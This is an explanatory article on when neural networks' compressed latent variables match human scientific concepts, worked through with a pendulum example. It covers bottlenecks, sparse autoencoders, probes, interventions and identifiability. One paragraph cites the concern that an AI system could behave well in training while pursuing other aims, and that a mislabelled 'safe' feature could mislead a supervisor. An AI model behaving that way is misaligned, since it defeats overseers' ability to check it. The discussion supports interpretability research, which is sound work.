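# When compressed learned representations match human scientific concepts

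## Compressed representations and scientific variables

A latent representation is the set of internal numbers into which a neural network encodes its input and from which it computes its output. The network is a chain of simple calculations governed by adjustable weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, without anyone choosing what the internal numbers mean. Researchers can constrain these numbers, though, by allowing only a few of them or by requiring most of them to be zero at any one time. Some networks constrained this way have learned quantities that physicists already had names for, while others predict just as accurately from numbers that nobody has managed to name. Why the outcomes differ is an open question in machine learning, and it has become a practical one for people who supervise AI systems.

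### From pixels to two numbers

*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) starts from a video of a swinging pendulum. Each frame is 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, which makes 49,152 numbers. A physicist needs only two numbers to predict the rest of the swing: the arm's angle and its angular velocity, or how fast the angle is changing. A single frame is therefore highly redundant, but it is also incomplete, because it shows where the arm is without showing which way or how fast it is moving. Finding the velocity takes at least two frames.

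Angle and angular velocity are state variables, a complete and non-redundant set of quantities that determines how a system will evolve. Any complete description of the pendulum needs at least two variables, and that minimum is its intrinsic dimension. More than one pair will work. Chen and colleagues mention kinetic and potential energy as another possible pair, although strictly the energies don't specify which side the arm is on or which way it is moving. No textbook uses the sum and difference of angle and angular velocity, each measured in a fixed unit, but that pair predicts the swing exactly as well because the original values can be calculated from it.

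To get from pixels to a short description, Chen and colleagues trained a network in two halves. The encoder takes two consecutive frames and turns them into a list of numbers, the latent representation. The decoder receives that list and produces a guess at the next two frames. Training compares the guess with what the camera actually recorded and adjusts the weights in both halves to shrink the average squared difference:

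loss = average of ‖D(E(X_t)) − X_{t+dt}‖²

Here X_t is the pair of frames at time t, X_{t+dt} is the pair that follows, E is the encoder, and D is the decoder. The formula contains no angle, and nobody labels the frames. If the predictions are accurate, everything about the pendulum that matters for the next frames must have passed through the list between the encoder and decoder. When the target is the input itself instead of the frames that follow, the same arrangement is an autoencoder.

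### Few units

The most direct way to compress is a bottleneck, a layer with few units through which all information must pass. Krenn's *Physics Insights from Neural Networks* describes how the designers of SciNet, a network built at ETH Zurich to solve simple physics problems, cut its middle layer from 100 units to 2 for one task. The width is hard to choose because, as Chen and colleagues note, a wide layer hides the compact variables among superfluous ones, while a narrow one may fail to fit the data. When they shrank the layer directly to the intrinsic dimension, the predictions failed. Two numbers are enough in principle to describe a pendulum, but training does not always find a good way to use them.

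The information a compressed representation should keep depends on the task. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the standard ideal, called the information bottleneck principle, that the representation should hold as much task-relevant information as the input does and nothing else. SciNet's designers, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, likewise ask only that the latent numbers suffice to answer the questions put to the network. The variables a network learns therefore depend on the questions as well as the physics. For example, a network that had to report only the total energy of a frictionless pendulum could use a single number, from which the arm's position could not be recovered.

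Counting units is also a crude way to limit information, since one number with enough decimal places can hold a great deal. The variational autoencoder puts a price on the information itself. For each latent unit its encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a noisy draw, z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard bell curve. Training then minimises

reconstruction error + β × (sum over units of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²))

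The bracketed penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far each unit's distribution is from the standard bell curve. It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, but then the unit sends the decoder only noise. To transmit information, the encoder has to spread the means apart or reduce the noise, and both raise the penalty. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats each unit as a noisy channel and the penalty as an upper limit on the information transmitted per example. Without the penalty, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, the encoder could give every input a narrow distribution far from the others, and nothing would make neighbouring codes mean similar things.

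Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary variational autoencoder, and larger values compress the representation more. Burgess and colleagues trained both kinds on pictures of a blurred spot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. With β = 1 the network spread the two coordinates over four latent units, while with β = 150 it used only two. In a further test, they gave a model the true properties of some simple shapes and had it learn how precisely to transmit each one as they slowly raised the total amount of information it could transmit. At 3.1 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits), the pictures it rebuilt showed only position. Size had appeared by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8.

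That order probably arises because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place greatly worsens a pixel-by-pixel score, while a slightly wrong rotation barely affects it. This kind of compression ranks properties by how much they contribute to the training score, which may differ from how a scientist would rank them. For example, a speck covering three pixels would rank last even if it decided the outcome of an experiment.

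### Few active features

The other kind of compression, a sparsity constraint, allows many units but lets only a few be active at once. It suits a world that contains many kinds of things, very few of which are present in any given scene.

Networks seem to exploit this fact about the world without being explicitly trained to. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a standard image network, adding the activations (the numbers a layer holds for a given input) for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball gives roughly the activations for a picture of both. Each concept behaves like a direction, or feature, and a scene is roughly a sum of directions. A layer of 100 units has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold more if some of them overlap, which researchers call superposition.

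In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to store five features in two units. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

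*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an even smaller case that shows why rarity helps. A single number stores two on–off features as the first minus the second. A positive value means the first is on, and a negative value means the second is on. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel to zero. If each is independently on one time in twenty, both are on once in 400 cases, and a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 95% of each feature's variance. A linear decoder can never recover more than half, however rare the features are, so information that is present in the representation can look half missing.

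The sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the packing. It works on the activations of a model that has already been through training, h, and rewrites them as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary:

z = ReLU(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and z records how strongly each one is active. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to make the copy ĥ close to h, with a penalty on the total size of z that pushes most of its entries to zero. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest few entries. Because z is far longer than h, it is compressed only in the sense that few entries are active at once. By 2024 Anthropic had fitted a dictionary of 34 million entries to its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and Shi and colleagues report that roughly 12 million of them were live. To interpret an entry, researchers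 look at the inputs that activate it and try to say what they have in common.

An early result suggests that sparsity can make representations more readable. According to Klindt and colleagues, Murphy and co-workers (2012) compressed statistics about English words into two representations, one dense and one sparse. The two predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, but on a test of whether people could make sense of the individual units, precision was 46% for the dense representation and 92% for the sparse one.

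### Instruments for reading a representation

A probe is a small model, often just a linear formula, trained to predict a named quantity from another model's activations. For example, a probe can be trained on the latent numbers and measured angles for a few thousand pendulum frames, then tested on whether it predicts the angle in new frames. Success shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats as a central weakness of the method. Shi and colleagues add that probes can read a wide range of quantities even from networks with random, untrained weights.

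A causal intervention goes further by changing or deleting part of the representation to see whether the output changes. One team found single units in language models that responded to French text, then deleted one such unit from each of two models. Prediction error rose by 8% in a model with 70 million weights and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, so a unit can detect French quite well in a network that hardly depends on that unit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions can then confirm.

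Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits numerical data, choosing both the form of the formula and its constants. The search is NP-hard, according to *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025), and it needs variables to work on. Schmidt and Lipson used it in 2009 to recover conservation laws from motion data, but they supplied quantities such as a pendulum's angle and angular velocity in advance. Combined with an encoder, the method could use the latent numbers as its variables, or look for a formula that links them to a quantity a scientist already suspects, as Iten and colleagues propose.

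### Science as compression

The hope that any of this will produce scientific concepts rests on an old view of what science does. Ernst Mach and Karl Pearson held that scientific laws promote "economy of thought", and the cosmologist John Barrow called science "the search for compression in the world"; *Information Compression, Intelligence, Computing, and Mathematics* (2013) collects these and similar remarks. The favourite example is Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of planetary observations by Tycho Brahe to three laws. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, put the idea formally. A model M compresses data D when

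L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

where L is length in bits: the cost of stating the laws, plus the cost of recording whatever the laws fail to predict, comes to less than the raw data. Iten and colleagues designed SciNet on this picture, with a physicist who boils observations down to a few parameters and answers later questions from those alone. If compression led Kepler to ellipses, perhaps it will lead a network there too.

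Queloz and Beckmann also caution that compression is "promiscuous", since very different structures can shorten the same data. A stenographer could make Brahe's catalogue much shorter by rewriting it in shorthand, without learning anything about the planets. This case is easy to detect because the shorthand cannot be used to predict where Venus will be next week. Encodings that predict perfectly well but differ from the textbook's, like the sum and difference of the pendulum's variables, are harder cases. Sparsity does not remove the difficulty. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data made from two clouds of points, where a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 entries beat the best two-entry dictionary on the combined score for accuracy and sparsity, over a wide range of settings.

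Another difference from Kepler is that his laws are short in their entirety, while a bottlenecked network is compact only at the bottleneck. The latent representation may hold just two numbers, but the encoder and decoder can contain millions of weights, and the basic training objective has no penalty for them. In the notation above, the bottleneck limits what the network records about each observation but barely constrains L(M). People also have to remember theories and teach them to others, and Queloz and Beckmann think these social demands account for much of the simplicity of human theories. A system trained only for accuracy doesn't face these demands, and will tend towards what they call opaque understanding, in which a model predicts well but is too complicated to state. Established theories may also be the wrong standard for judging learned representations. Iten and colleagues suggest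 that these theories may owe their form to earlier theories and need not be the simplest account of the data.

The question matters for AI safety because people can check a model's beliefs only in terms they understand. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that behavioural tests are not robust against a system that behaves well in training while pursuing other aims, which is one reason to examine its representations directly. But this helps only if those representations can be put into human terms, and in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that machines and people use different concepts. They warn in particular about labels. In 2017 OpenAI reported a single unit that tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well, and the name "sentiment neuron" encourages people to assume that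 it represents what they mean by sentiment. The same mistake about a unit labelled "safe" could lead a supervisor to approve a plan that no person would call safe. Ontology identification is the problem of locating human concepts inside a world model built from other concepts. It is much easier if compression tends to produce human concepts anyway.

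## Five ways a representation can match a concept

Papers use different criteria for saying that a network has discovered a physical concept. A researcher might say that a network discovered angular velocity because it ended up with two latent units, because the velocity can be calculated from those units, or because one unit rises and falls with the velocity. A network can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others, and at least five are worth distinguishing.

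| Sense of "match" | Usual test |
|---|---|
| 1. The right number of variables | Estimate the intrinsic dimension of the latent representation |
| 2. The same information, up to a recoding | Nonlinear regression from the latent numbers to the human quantities |
| 3. The same quantities, each on its own unit or direction | Linear probes and disentanglement scores |
| 4. The model uses the quantity in its computation | Causal intervention |
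| 5. The model generalises to new tasks by means of the quantity | Further training on small tasks that depend only on it |

A recoding is an invertible change of variables, such as replacing angle and angular velocity with their sum and difference. It keeps all the information but changes what each variable means. Baker and colleagues make similar distinctions between notions of representation in neuroscience, philosophy and computer science. Some researchers in these fields call any state that carries information a representation, some require a usable format, and some require that the system use the information. They think each notion serves a different kind of research, so the stricter ones are not more correct. The five senses also don't form a strict order, since a network could spread angular velocity over a dozen units, failing the third test, and still rely on it for every prediction.

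### The right number and the right information

A pendulum is an easy case for the first test, because its state is known to have two dimensions. In *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) trained a network on video of a real pendulum without requiring it to reconstruct any frames. An encoder turns two consecutive frames into a few latent numbers, and a second network uses these to predict the latent numbers for the next, overlapping pair. Training maximises the mutual information between the two sets, which is how much the earlier numbers reduce uncertainty about the later ones. This score rose when the researchers increased the latent numbers from one to two, then levelled off. Even when they allowed eight, the estimated intrinsic dimension stayed close to two.

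This establishes how many variables there are, but little about what they represent. Suppose the lamp above the pendulum flickered at random. A network with one unit for the arm's angle and one for the lamp's brightness would also have two variables, but nobody could tell from them which way the arm was moving. An autoencoder might learn such a pair, since it has to reconstruct the lighting as well as the arm. Martini and colleagues avoid autoencoders because the information needed to reconstruct an image may not be the information that determines what happens next.

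Researchers test whether a representation contains the human quantities by predicting them from the latent numbers with a flexible formula, usually a small network. Martini and colleagues froze their encoder and trained two small probes on its output. With two latent numbers, both probes recovered angle and angular velocity accurately, and with one they recovered neither. The probes could recover the angle after the encoder had trained on four to eight videos, but angular velocity took about 256. A stricter test would also predict the latent numbers from the angle and angular velocity, because a representation that also held the lamp's brightness would pass the first test.

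### Angle and velocity, or energy and phase

Neither of the two latent numbers in this network is the angle or the angular velocity. Plotted against each other, they form a ring-shaped map, in which direction from the centre gives the arm's angle and distance from the centre gives its angular velocity. Apart from rotation, reflection and some local stretching, the map is

z₁ = (ω + c) cos θ, z₂ = (ω + c) sin θ

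where θ is the angle, ω is the angular velocity, and c is a constant that keeps the distance positive. Both quantities are easy to get back (ω is √(z₁² + z₂²) − c), so the information is right. But the quantities do not have units or directions of their own. A linear probe on z₁ and z₂ could not read the velocity at all, since a linear formula that takes the same value all the way round a circle takes that value everywhere.

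Part of this failure is unavoidable because an angle wraps around, so a single unit encoding it would have to jump in value as the arm passed from 359 degrees to 0. Other failures don't have this cause. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose output contains the identity of the object in view, but in a form that needs more processing before a linear formula can extract it.

Besides linear probes, researchers use disentanglement scores to test whether a representation keeps quantities separate. One common kind takes the information that the most informative unit carries about each quantity and subtracts the information that the second most informative unit carries. All such scores need a list of quantities to look for, and even the pendulum can be described by more than one good list.

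Physicists often describe a swing by its energy and its phase, which is how far through its cycle it has got. In convenient units the energy is

E = ½ω² − cos θ

Without friction, the energy E never changes, and the phase advances at a steady rate that depends only on E. For a pendulum that swings without going over the top, energy and phase specify the state as completely as angle and angular velocity do. Energy and phase are convenient for working out when the arm will return, and angle and angular velocity for working out where it is and how fast it is moving.

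Lusch, Kutz and Brunton (2017), in *Deep learning for universal linear embeddings of nonlinear dynamics*, trained an autoencoder whose representation came close to this second description. They gave it simulated angles and angular velocities of a pendulum swinging back and forth. They required the latent point to rotate about the centre at each time step, at a rate that a helper network calculated from the point's distance to the centre. The trained network mapped the swings to nearly concentric circles. A frictionless pendulum keeps its energy, so each circle corresponds to one energy, and position round the circle gives the phase.

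Both networks therefore produced a plane best described by distance and direction, but distance corresponds to angular velocity in one and energy in the other. The difference probably comes from the constraints the researchers placed on the latent numbers, and perhaps also from the data, since Martini and colleagues' videos included full rotations.

For small swings the two descriptions have a simple relation. If A is the size of the swing in radians and φ is the phase,

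θ ≈ A cos φ, ω ≈ −A sin φ, E + 1 ≈ ½A²

Energy and phase then give the distance and direction of a point whose coordinates are angle and angular velocity. For example, an arm at 0.3 radians with an angular velocity of −0.4 is at a distance of A = 0.5. Its energy is 0.125 above the resting level, and it is about 15% of the way through its cycle. A network with one unit for angle and another for angular velocity would score perfectly on separateness against those variables, and badly against energy and phase. A network with one unit for energy and one for phase would get the opposite result. Both networks hold the same information, and both match textbook descriptions. Because even a pendulum can be described by more than one set of human concepts, researchers who claim that a network has separate units for them need to say which set they scored it against.

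Separate units may also help less than people hope. In experiments by Montero and co-workers, cited by Baker and colleagues, networks with more disentangled representations were not necessarily better at handling new combinations of familiar properties.

### What a probe can establish

The tests for information and for separate quantities both rely on probes, which are themselves trained models. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that if a representation keeps all the information in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A large network trained as a probe on the raw pendulum frames would predict the angular velocity correctly because the probe itself had learned to compute it.

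Their remedy is to give the probe a second task that it can learn only by memorising. They probed ELMo, a language model of the time, for parts of speech, using 45 possible tags. For the control task they assigned every distinct word a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared. The measure they propose is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe could memorise nearly anything, so its success on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its real accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. Barez and colleagues still present the measure in their 2026 review, and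 warn that when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether a probe has exploited spurious features.

Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on the random version. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective of the probes compared, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption behind control tasks that a representation cannot already encode the information a random task needs.

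This kind of control also detects only memorising. For continuous quantities, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values, trains the probe on them ten times, and reports 1 − (probe error ÷ average error on the shuffled targets). But no probe can predict shuffled targets in new examples, so the large network that calculated angular velocity from raw frames would still score close to 1. It is more informative to compare the probe with the same probe trained on the raw frames or on an untrained network's activations, because any advantage then comes from what training did to the representation.

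Even a well-controlled probe does not settle which concept a network has learned. Räz (2023) argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that the main methods for detecting concepts all rely on limited sets of examples, and that examples do not determine a meaning. In one image network, researchers identified a concept of "airplane" that had emerged while the network was learning to classify airfields and hangars. The network might instead have been responding to shiny tubes with horizontal bars, which occupy the same part of the picture. Räz takes this point from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that what a word refers to is indeterminate in the same way. A second objection, Bas van Fraassen's "best of a bad lot," applies when software picks the best label from a fixed list, because the right concept may not be on the list.

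In the pendulum example, the equivalent of the shiny tube is the sideways distance of the end of the arm, which is proportional to the sine of the angle. At five degrees from the vertical, the angle in radians and its sine differ by about 0.1%, so a probe trained on small swings cannot distinguish a unit that tracks the angle from one that tracks the distance. Larger swings separate them easily, since the distance is the same at 150 degrees as at 30. Räz's partial remedies, combining independent methods or making synthetic data with labeled intermediate concepts, also supply cases where the candidate concepts differ, but they help only with candidates that somebody has thought of.

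### Whether the model uses the quantity

A model can often solve a task without the quantity a person would use. Suppose a model sees the pair x = 2, y = 6 from a line y = wx and has to find y when x = 5. It could calculate the slope, 6 ÷ 2 = 3, and multiply it by 5 to get 15. It could also get 15 without calculating the slope, by dividing 5 by 2 and multiplying 6 by the result.

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers, the design behind today's language models, on this task. Probes could usually read the slope in the larger ones. To test whether the models used it, the researchers learned which internal state goes with each slope, then overwrote each model's state with the one for a slope of 0.5. A model that used the slope should then answer as if it were 0.5, whatever data it had seen. This worked in 4 of the 25 models,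 partly worked in 5 and failed in 16. Some of the failures were presumably small models that had never encoded the slope, so we can't tell from these counts how often a readable slope went unused.

Their second experiment gives a clearer case. The models had to predict the position and velocity of a mass on a spring, and Kantamneni and colleagues considered three numerical methods they might use. The matrix exponential uses a table of four numbers to calculate the position and velocity at the next time step exactly. The other two methods are approximations that are accurate only for short steps. Probes found the characteristic quantities of all three methods, explaining at best 84% of the variance for the matrix exponential and 66% and 67% for the others. Interventions showed a clearer difference. When the researchers replaced a model's internal state with one rebuilt from the matrix exponential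 alone, 72% of the models still predicted better than guessing, compared with 44% for each of the other methods, and the errors were about ten times smaller than with those methods.

The researchers then built artificial internal states from the matrix exponential alone, and the probes detected the other two methods about as strongly as in the real models. Two of the three readable quantities were therefore probably by-products of the matrix exponential. The evidence was much weaker for a spring with friction, so the result may not carry over even to slightly harder physics.

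### Generalising to new tasks

A quantity that drives a model's predictions on one task may have little influence when the model learns another task, as seems to happen with the board position in models trained on the game Othello. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this last sense of match, called an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. A learner that has seen only a few examples has to extrapolate to other cases, and how it does so shows which cases it treats as alike.

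One test world is a row of five positions. A walker starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put, without stepping off either end. The model receives only the list of moves and learns to predict the next one. The true state is the walker's position, so "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" lead to the same state, position 2.

After this training, the researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model (train it further) on 100 sequences, each with the label of the position where it ends. They do this 100 times, always starting from the original model and drawing new labels, and compare predictions on sequences left out of the fine-tuning. A model that extrapolates by position should give two sequences that end in the same place the same prediction, whatever the labels were. It should often give different predictions to sequences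 that end in different places. The two scores are

R-IB = E[ 1(m̂_D(X_i), m̂_D(X_j)) | φ(X_i) = φ(X_j) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m̂_D(X_i), m̂_D(X_j)) | φ(X_i) ≠ φ(X_j) ]

Here D is one of the small labelled datasets, m̂_D is the model after fine-tuning on it, and X_i and X_j are two new sequences. The state φ(X) is the position where X ends, 1(·,·) equals 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they differ, and E is the average over datasets and pairs. R-IB measures how often the predictions agree when the two sequences end at the same position, and D-IB measures how often they differ when the sequences end at different positions. Both are necessary because a model that always predicted 0 would have a perfect R-IB. The labels are coin flips, so different positions share a label half the time, and even a perfect learner would have a D-IB of only one half. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the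 scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

| Model, five positions | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no training on moves | 0.268 | 0.742 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| LSTM, no training on moves | 0.456 | 0.718 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.782 | 0.921 |

The trained transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, yet it scored only 0.483 and 0.677. If the rescaling is linear, an R-IB of 0.483 means that two sequences ending in the same place got the same prediction about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory at every step, did much better, so having too few examples does not fully explain the transformer's low scores. The transformer's perfect record on legal moves is weak evidence that it tracks position, because staying put is legal everywhere and a model that always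 predicted "stay" would have the same record.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models were partly sorting sequences by which moves were legal next. Positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, while each end forbids one. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.626 between positions with the same legal moves and 0.710 between positions with different ones. This difference fits their suspicion but leaves much of the shortfall unexplained. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) suggests another cause, with evidence that transformers tend to learn separate solutions for sequences of different lengths, while recurrent networks such as the LSTM reuse one update at every step. A transformer may therefore represent position 2 after ten moves very differently from position 2 after ninety.

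The two scores depend only on which inputs share a state, so they are the same however a model encodes that state. This avoids a weakness of ordinary probes, but the scores therefore give no reason to prefer angle and angular velocity to energy and phase. For continuous quantities, Vafa and colleagues compare the model with an oracle, a learner that receives the true state. They have to specify which functions of the state count as reasonable, such as those that change smoothly with it. The result then depends on the choice of variables again, since a function that is simple in angle and angular velocity can be complicated in energy and phase. The experimenter also has to propose the state, which Vafa and colleagues list as a limitation. A low score shows that a model does not generalise by the proposed concepts, but finding out what it uses instead requires another guess and another test.

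## Why accurate prediction does not settle which variables are learned

Researchers would not have to guess at a network's variables if accurate prediction forced it to learn the textbook ones. Whether it does is a question about identifiability, the property that data and assumptions together fix the latent variables, up to harmless changes such as order and scale. In its strict form, a model is identifiable if two different settings a and b never produce the same distribution of data:

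P_a(x) = P_b(x) for every x ⟹ a = b

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the example of a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, and prints "heads" if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is 84% whether μ and σ are both 1 or both 2. Someone who sees only the tosses can learn to predict them as well as possible but can't tell which values of μ and σ the program uses.

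Researchers usually aim to represent each true variable in its own unit, in any order and on any scale, because they don't expect to recover the variables exactly. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) also defines a weaker goal, which only requires separating groups of variables from each other. For example, a network given a video of two pendulums could meet this goal by representing each pendulum in its own pair of units, even if each unit mixed that pendulum's angle and velocity.

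### Independence is not enough

The theory grew out of work on mixed signals. Suppose two microphones each record a weighted sum of two voices. Independent component analysis, or ICA, recombines the recordings so that the outputs are statistically independent, meaning that one carries no information about the other. If the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian (follows a bell curve), the outputs are the original voices, up to order and scale. The method fails when both sources are Gaussian because, once they are scaled to equal spread, the probability of a point depends only on its distance from the origin, so any rotation gives another pair of independent Gaussians.

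When the observed data can be a nonlinear mixture of the underlying sources, requiring the recovered sources to be independent does almost nothing to identify them. Darmois showed this in 1952 with a construction that works for any two measurements, such as people's height and weight. It replaces each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height, and together with height they still determine weight. Height therefore qualifies as one of the independent sources behind the data. But the same construction could start from weight, or from the sum of the two. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this result absurd, since any observed variable could count as a source.

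Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised the construction in 1999. They also gave a second construction, which mixes the sources but leaves their joint distribution unchanged, according to Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a theorem about disentanglement. Let z be a set of two or more independent latent variables with a probability density. There are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, although almost everywhere each component of f(z) depends on every component of z. A decoder that first undoes f produces the same data from f(z) as the original decoder produces from z. A representation that is disentangled with respect to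 z is therefore entangled with respect to f(z), and a learner that sees only the data has no basis for choosing between z and f(z).

In the proof, f first converts each variable to its percentile, then to the matching point on a standard Gaussian (bell curve). The variables are now independent Gaussians, so f can mix them by rotation without changing their distribution. It then reverses the first two steps. For example, if pictures vary independently in size and brightness, a picture at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness has Gaussian values of 1 and 0. Rotating by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and 0.71, which is the 76th percentile for both new variables. Each new variable is a blend of size and brightness, but across the whole set of pictures the new pair has the same distribution as the old one.

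The theorem leaves open whether practical methods have inductive biases that favour the right variables. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple pictures. They used six variants of the variational autoencoder, six penalty strengths for each, and 50 random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights, among other things. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a model with a poor penalty strength scored higher than one with a good penalty strength because it had a better seed.

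They also could not find a way to pick out the good runs without knowing the true factors. Reconstruction error and similar scores did not reliably track disentanglement. Settings that scored best on one measure and data set did at least as well as randomly chosen settings 80.7% of the time when only the seed changed. When the measure and data set changed too, the figure fell to 54.9%, little better than chance.

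### A scrambled pendulum

The theorem assumes that each picture is drawn independently, but the frames of a pendulum video are also related by a law of motion. A short calculation shows that, for small swings, this law still does not single out angle and velocity.

Measure the angle θ in units of a twentieth of a radian, so that typical swings stay small, and choose the unit of time so that one full cycle takes 2π. With ω for angular velocity and a dot for rate of change, the law is

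θ̇ = ω, ω̇ = −θ

Plotted on a plane, the state (θ, ω) circles the origin clockwise at a constant rate, at a distance r = √(θ² + ω²). Suppose the experimenter starts each video with an angle and a velocity drawn independently from a standard bell curve. Now rotate every point anticlockwise about the origin by k times its squared distance:

u = θ cos(kr²) − ω sin(kr²)

v = θ sin(kr²) + ω cos(kr²)

With k = π/2, each point makes r² quarter turns. The state (1, 0), an arm one unit to the side and momentarily still, makes one quarter turn and becomes (0, 1), which in textbook variables describes an arm passing through the bottom of its swing. The state (√2, 0) makes two quarter turns and becomes (−√2, 0), so an arm on one side is described as if it were on the other. The state (2, 0) makes four and ends where it began.

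The new variables recode the old ones. A rotation does not change a point's distance from the origin, so u² + v² = r². Anyone who has u and v can calculate r², rotate back by kr², and recover the angle and velocity.

The new variables are also independent and Gaussian. The probability density of the starting states is

(1/2π) e^(−r²/2)

which depends only on r. The map slides each circle around on itself and preserves area, so the density of (u, v) is the same formula with u² + v² in place of r². That factors into a standard bell curve for u times a standard bell curve for v.

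Finally, the law keeps its form. During a swing r stays constant, so the extra angle kr² stays constant too. The point (u, v) therefore circles the origin in the same direction and at the same rate as (θ, ω):

u̇ = v, v̇ = −u

The variable v is even the rate of change of u, just as velocity is the rate of change of angle. The scrambled variables give the right energy for the swing but shift its phase by an amount that depends only on the energy. The shift is therefore constant within a swing, so no one could detect it from a single video.

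Accurate prediction, compression to two numbers, independence and a simple law therefore cannot distinguish the scrambled pair from the textbook pair. A network could use u and v if its encoder applied the twist and its decoder undid it, and a loss that measures only prediction error would not change. This may be one reason some networks learned different variables each time researchers restarted training on the same videos.

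Friction would help a little. As the swing died away, r would shrink and the twist would unwind, so the scrambled point would circle at a rate that depended on the size of the swing. This would make the law for u and v more complicated than the textbook one, but a flexible network could still learn it.

### Pushes, labels and time

A push gives a clearer reason to prefer the textbook variables, because at the moment of impact it changes the velocity but not the angle. Adding one unit of velocity to an arm at (1, 0) moves it to (1, 1). In the scrambled variables, the same push changes both numbers, moving the state from (0, 1) to (−1, −1). If the arm is hanging at rest, the push moves (u, v) from (0, 0) to (−1, 0). A push of this size always adds 1 to ω, but its effect on u and v depends on the state in a complicated way.

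Adding pushes to the training data would not by itself rule out u and v, because a network that received the size of each push as an input could learn their complicated rule and still predict perfectly. Training rules out u and v only if it also requires each push to change as few latent variables as possible, an assumption known as mechanism sparsity. There must then be one latent variable that no push can change, so it can depend only on the angle. If the two latent variables must also be independent standard Gaussians, the only smooth recodings left are angle and velocity themselves, possibly with their signs reversed.

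Laboratory experiments can meet this assumption, since an experimenter can, for example, push a pendulum. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) notes that guarantees based on interventions generally need some control over the process that generates the data. Astronomers lack that control over the motion of planets. The interventions also have to act on the right variables. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) gives a case in which two latent variables remain Gaussian with equal spread under every available intervention, so a rotation that mixes them still cannot be detected.

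Labels can sometimes replace pushes. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, assume that each observation comes with a second observed quantity, such as a class label or the time. The latent variables must be independent for any given label, but their distributions must change from label to label. Imagine three batches of pendulum videos. In the first, the starting angle and velocity both have a spread of 1. In the second the angle has a spread of 2, and in the third the velocity does. For any opening pair of frames, compare its probability density in the second batch with its density in the first:

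ln p₂ − ln p₁ = (3/8)θ² − ln 2

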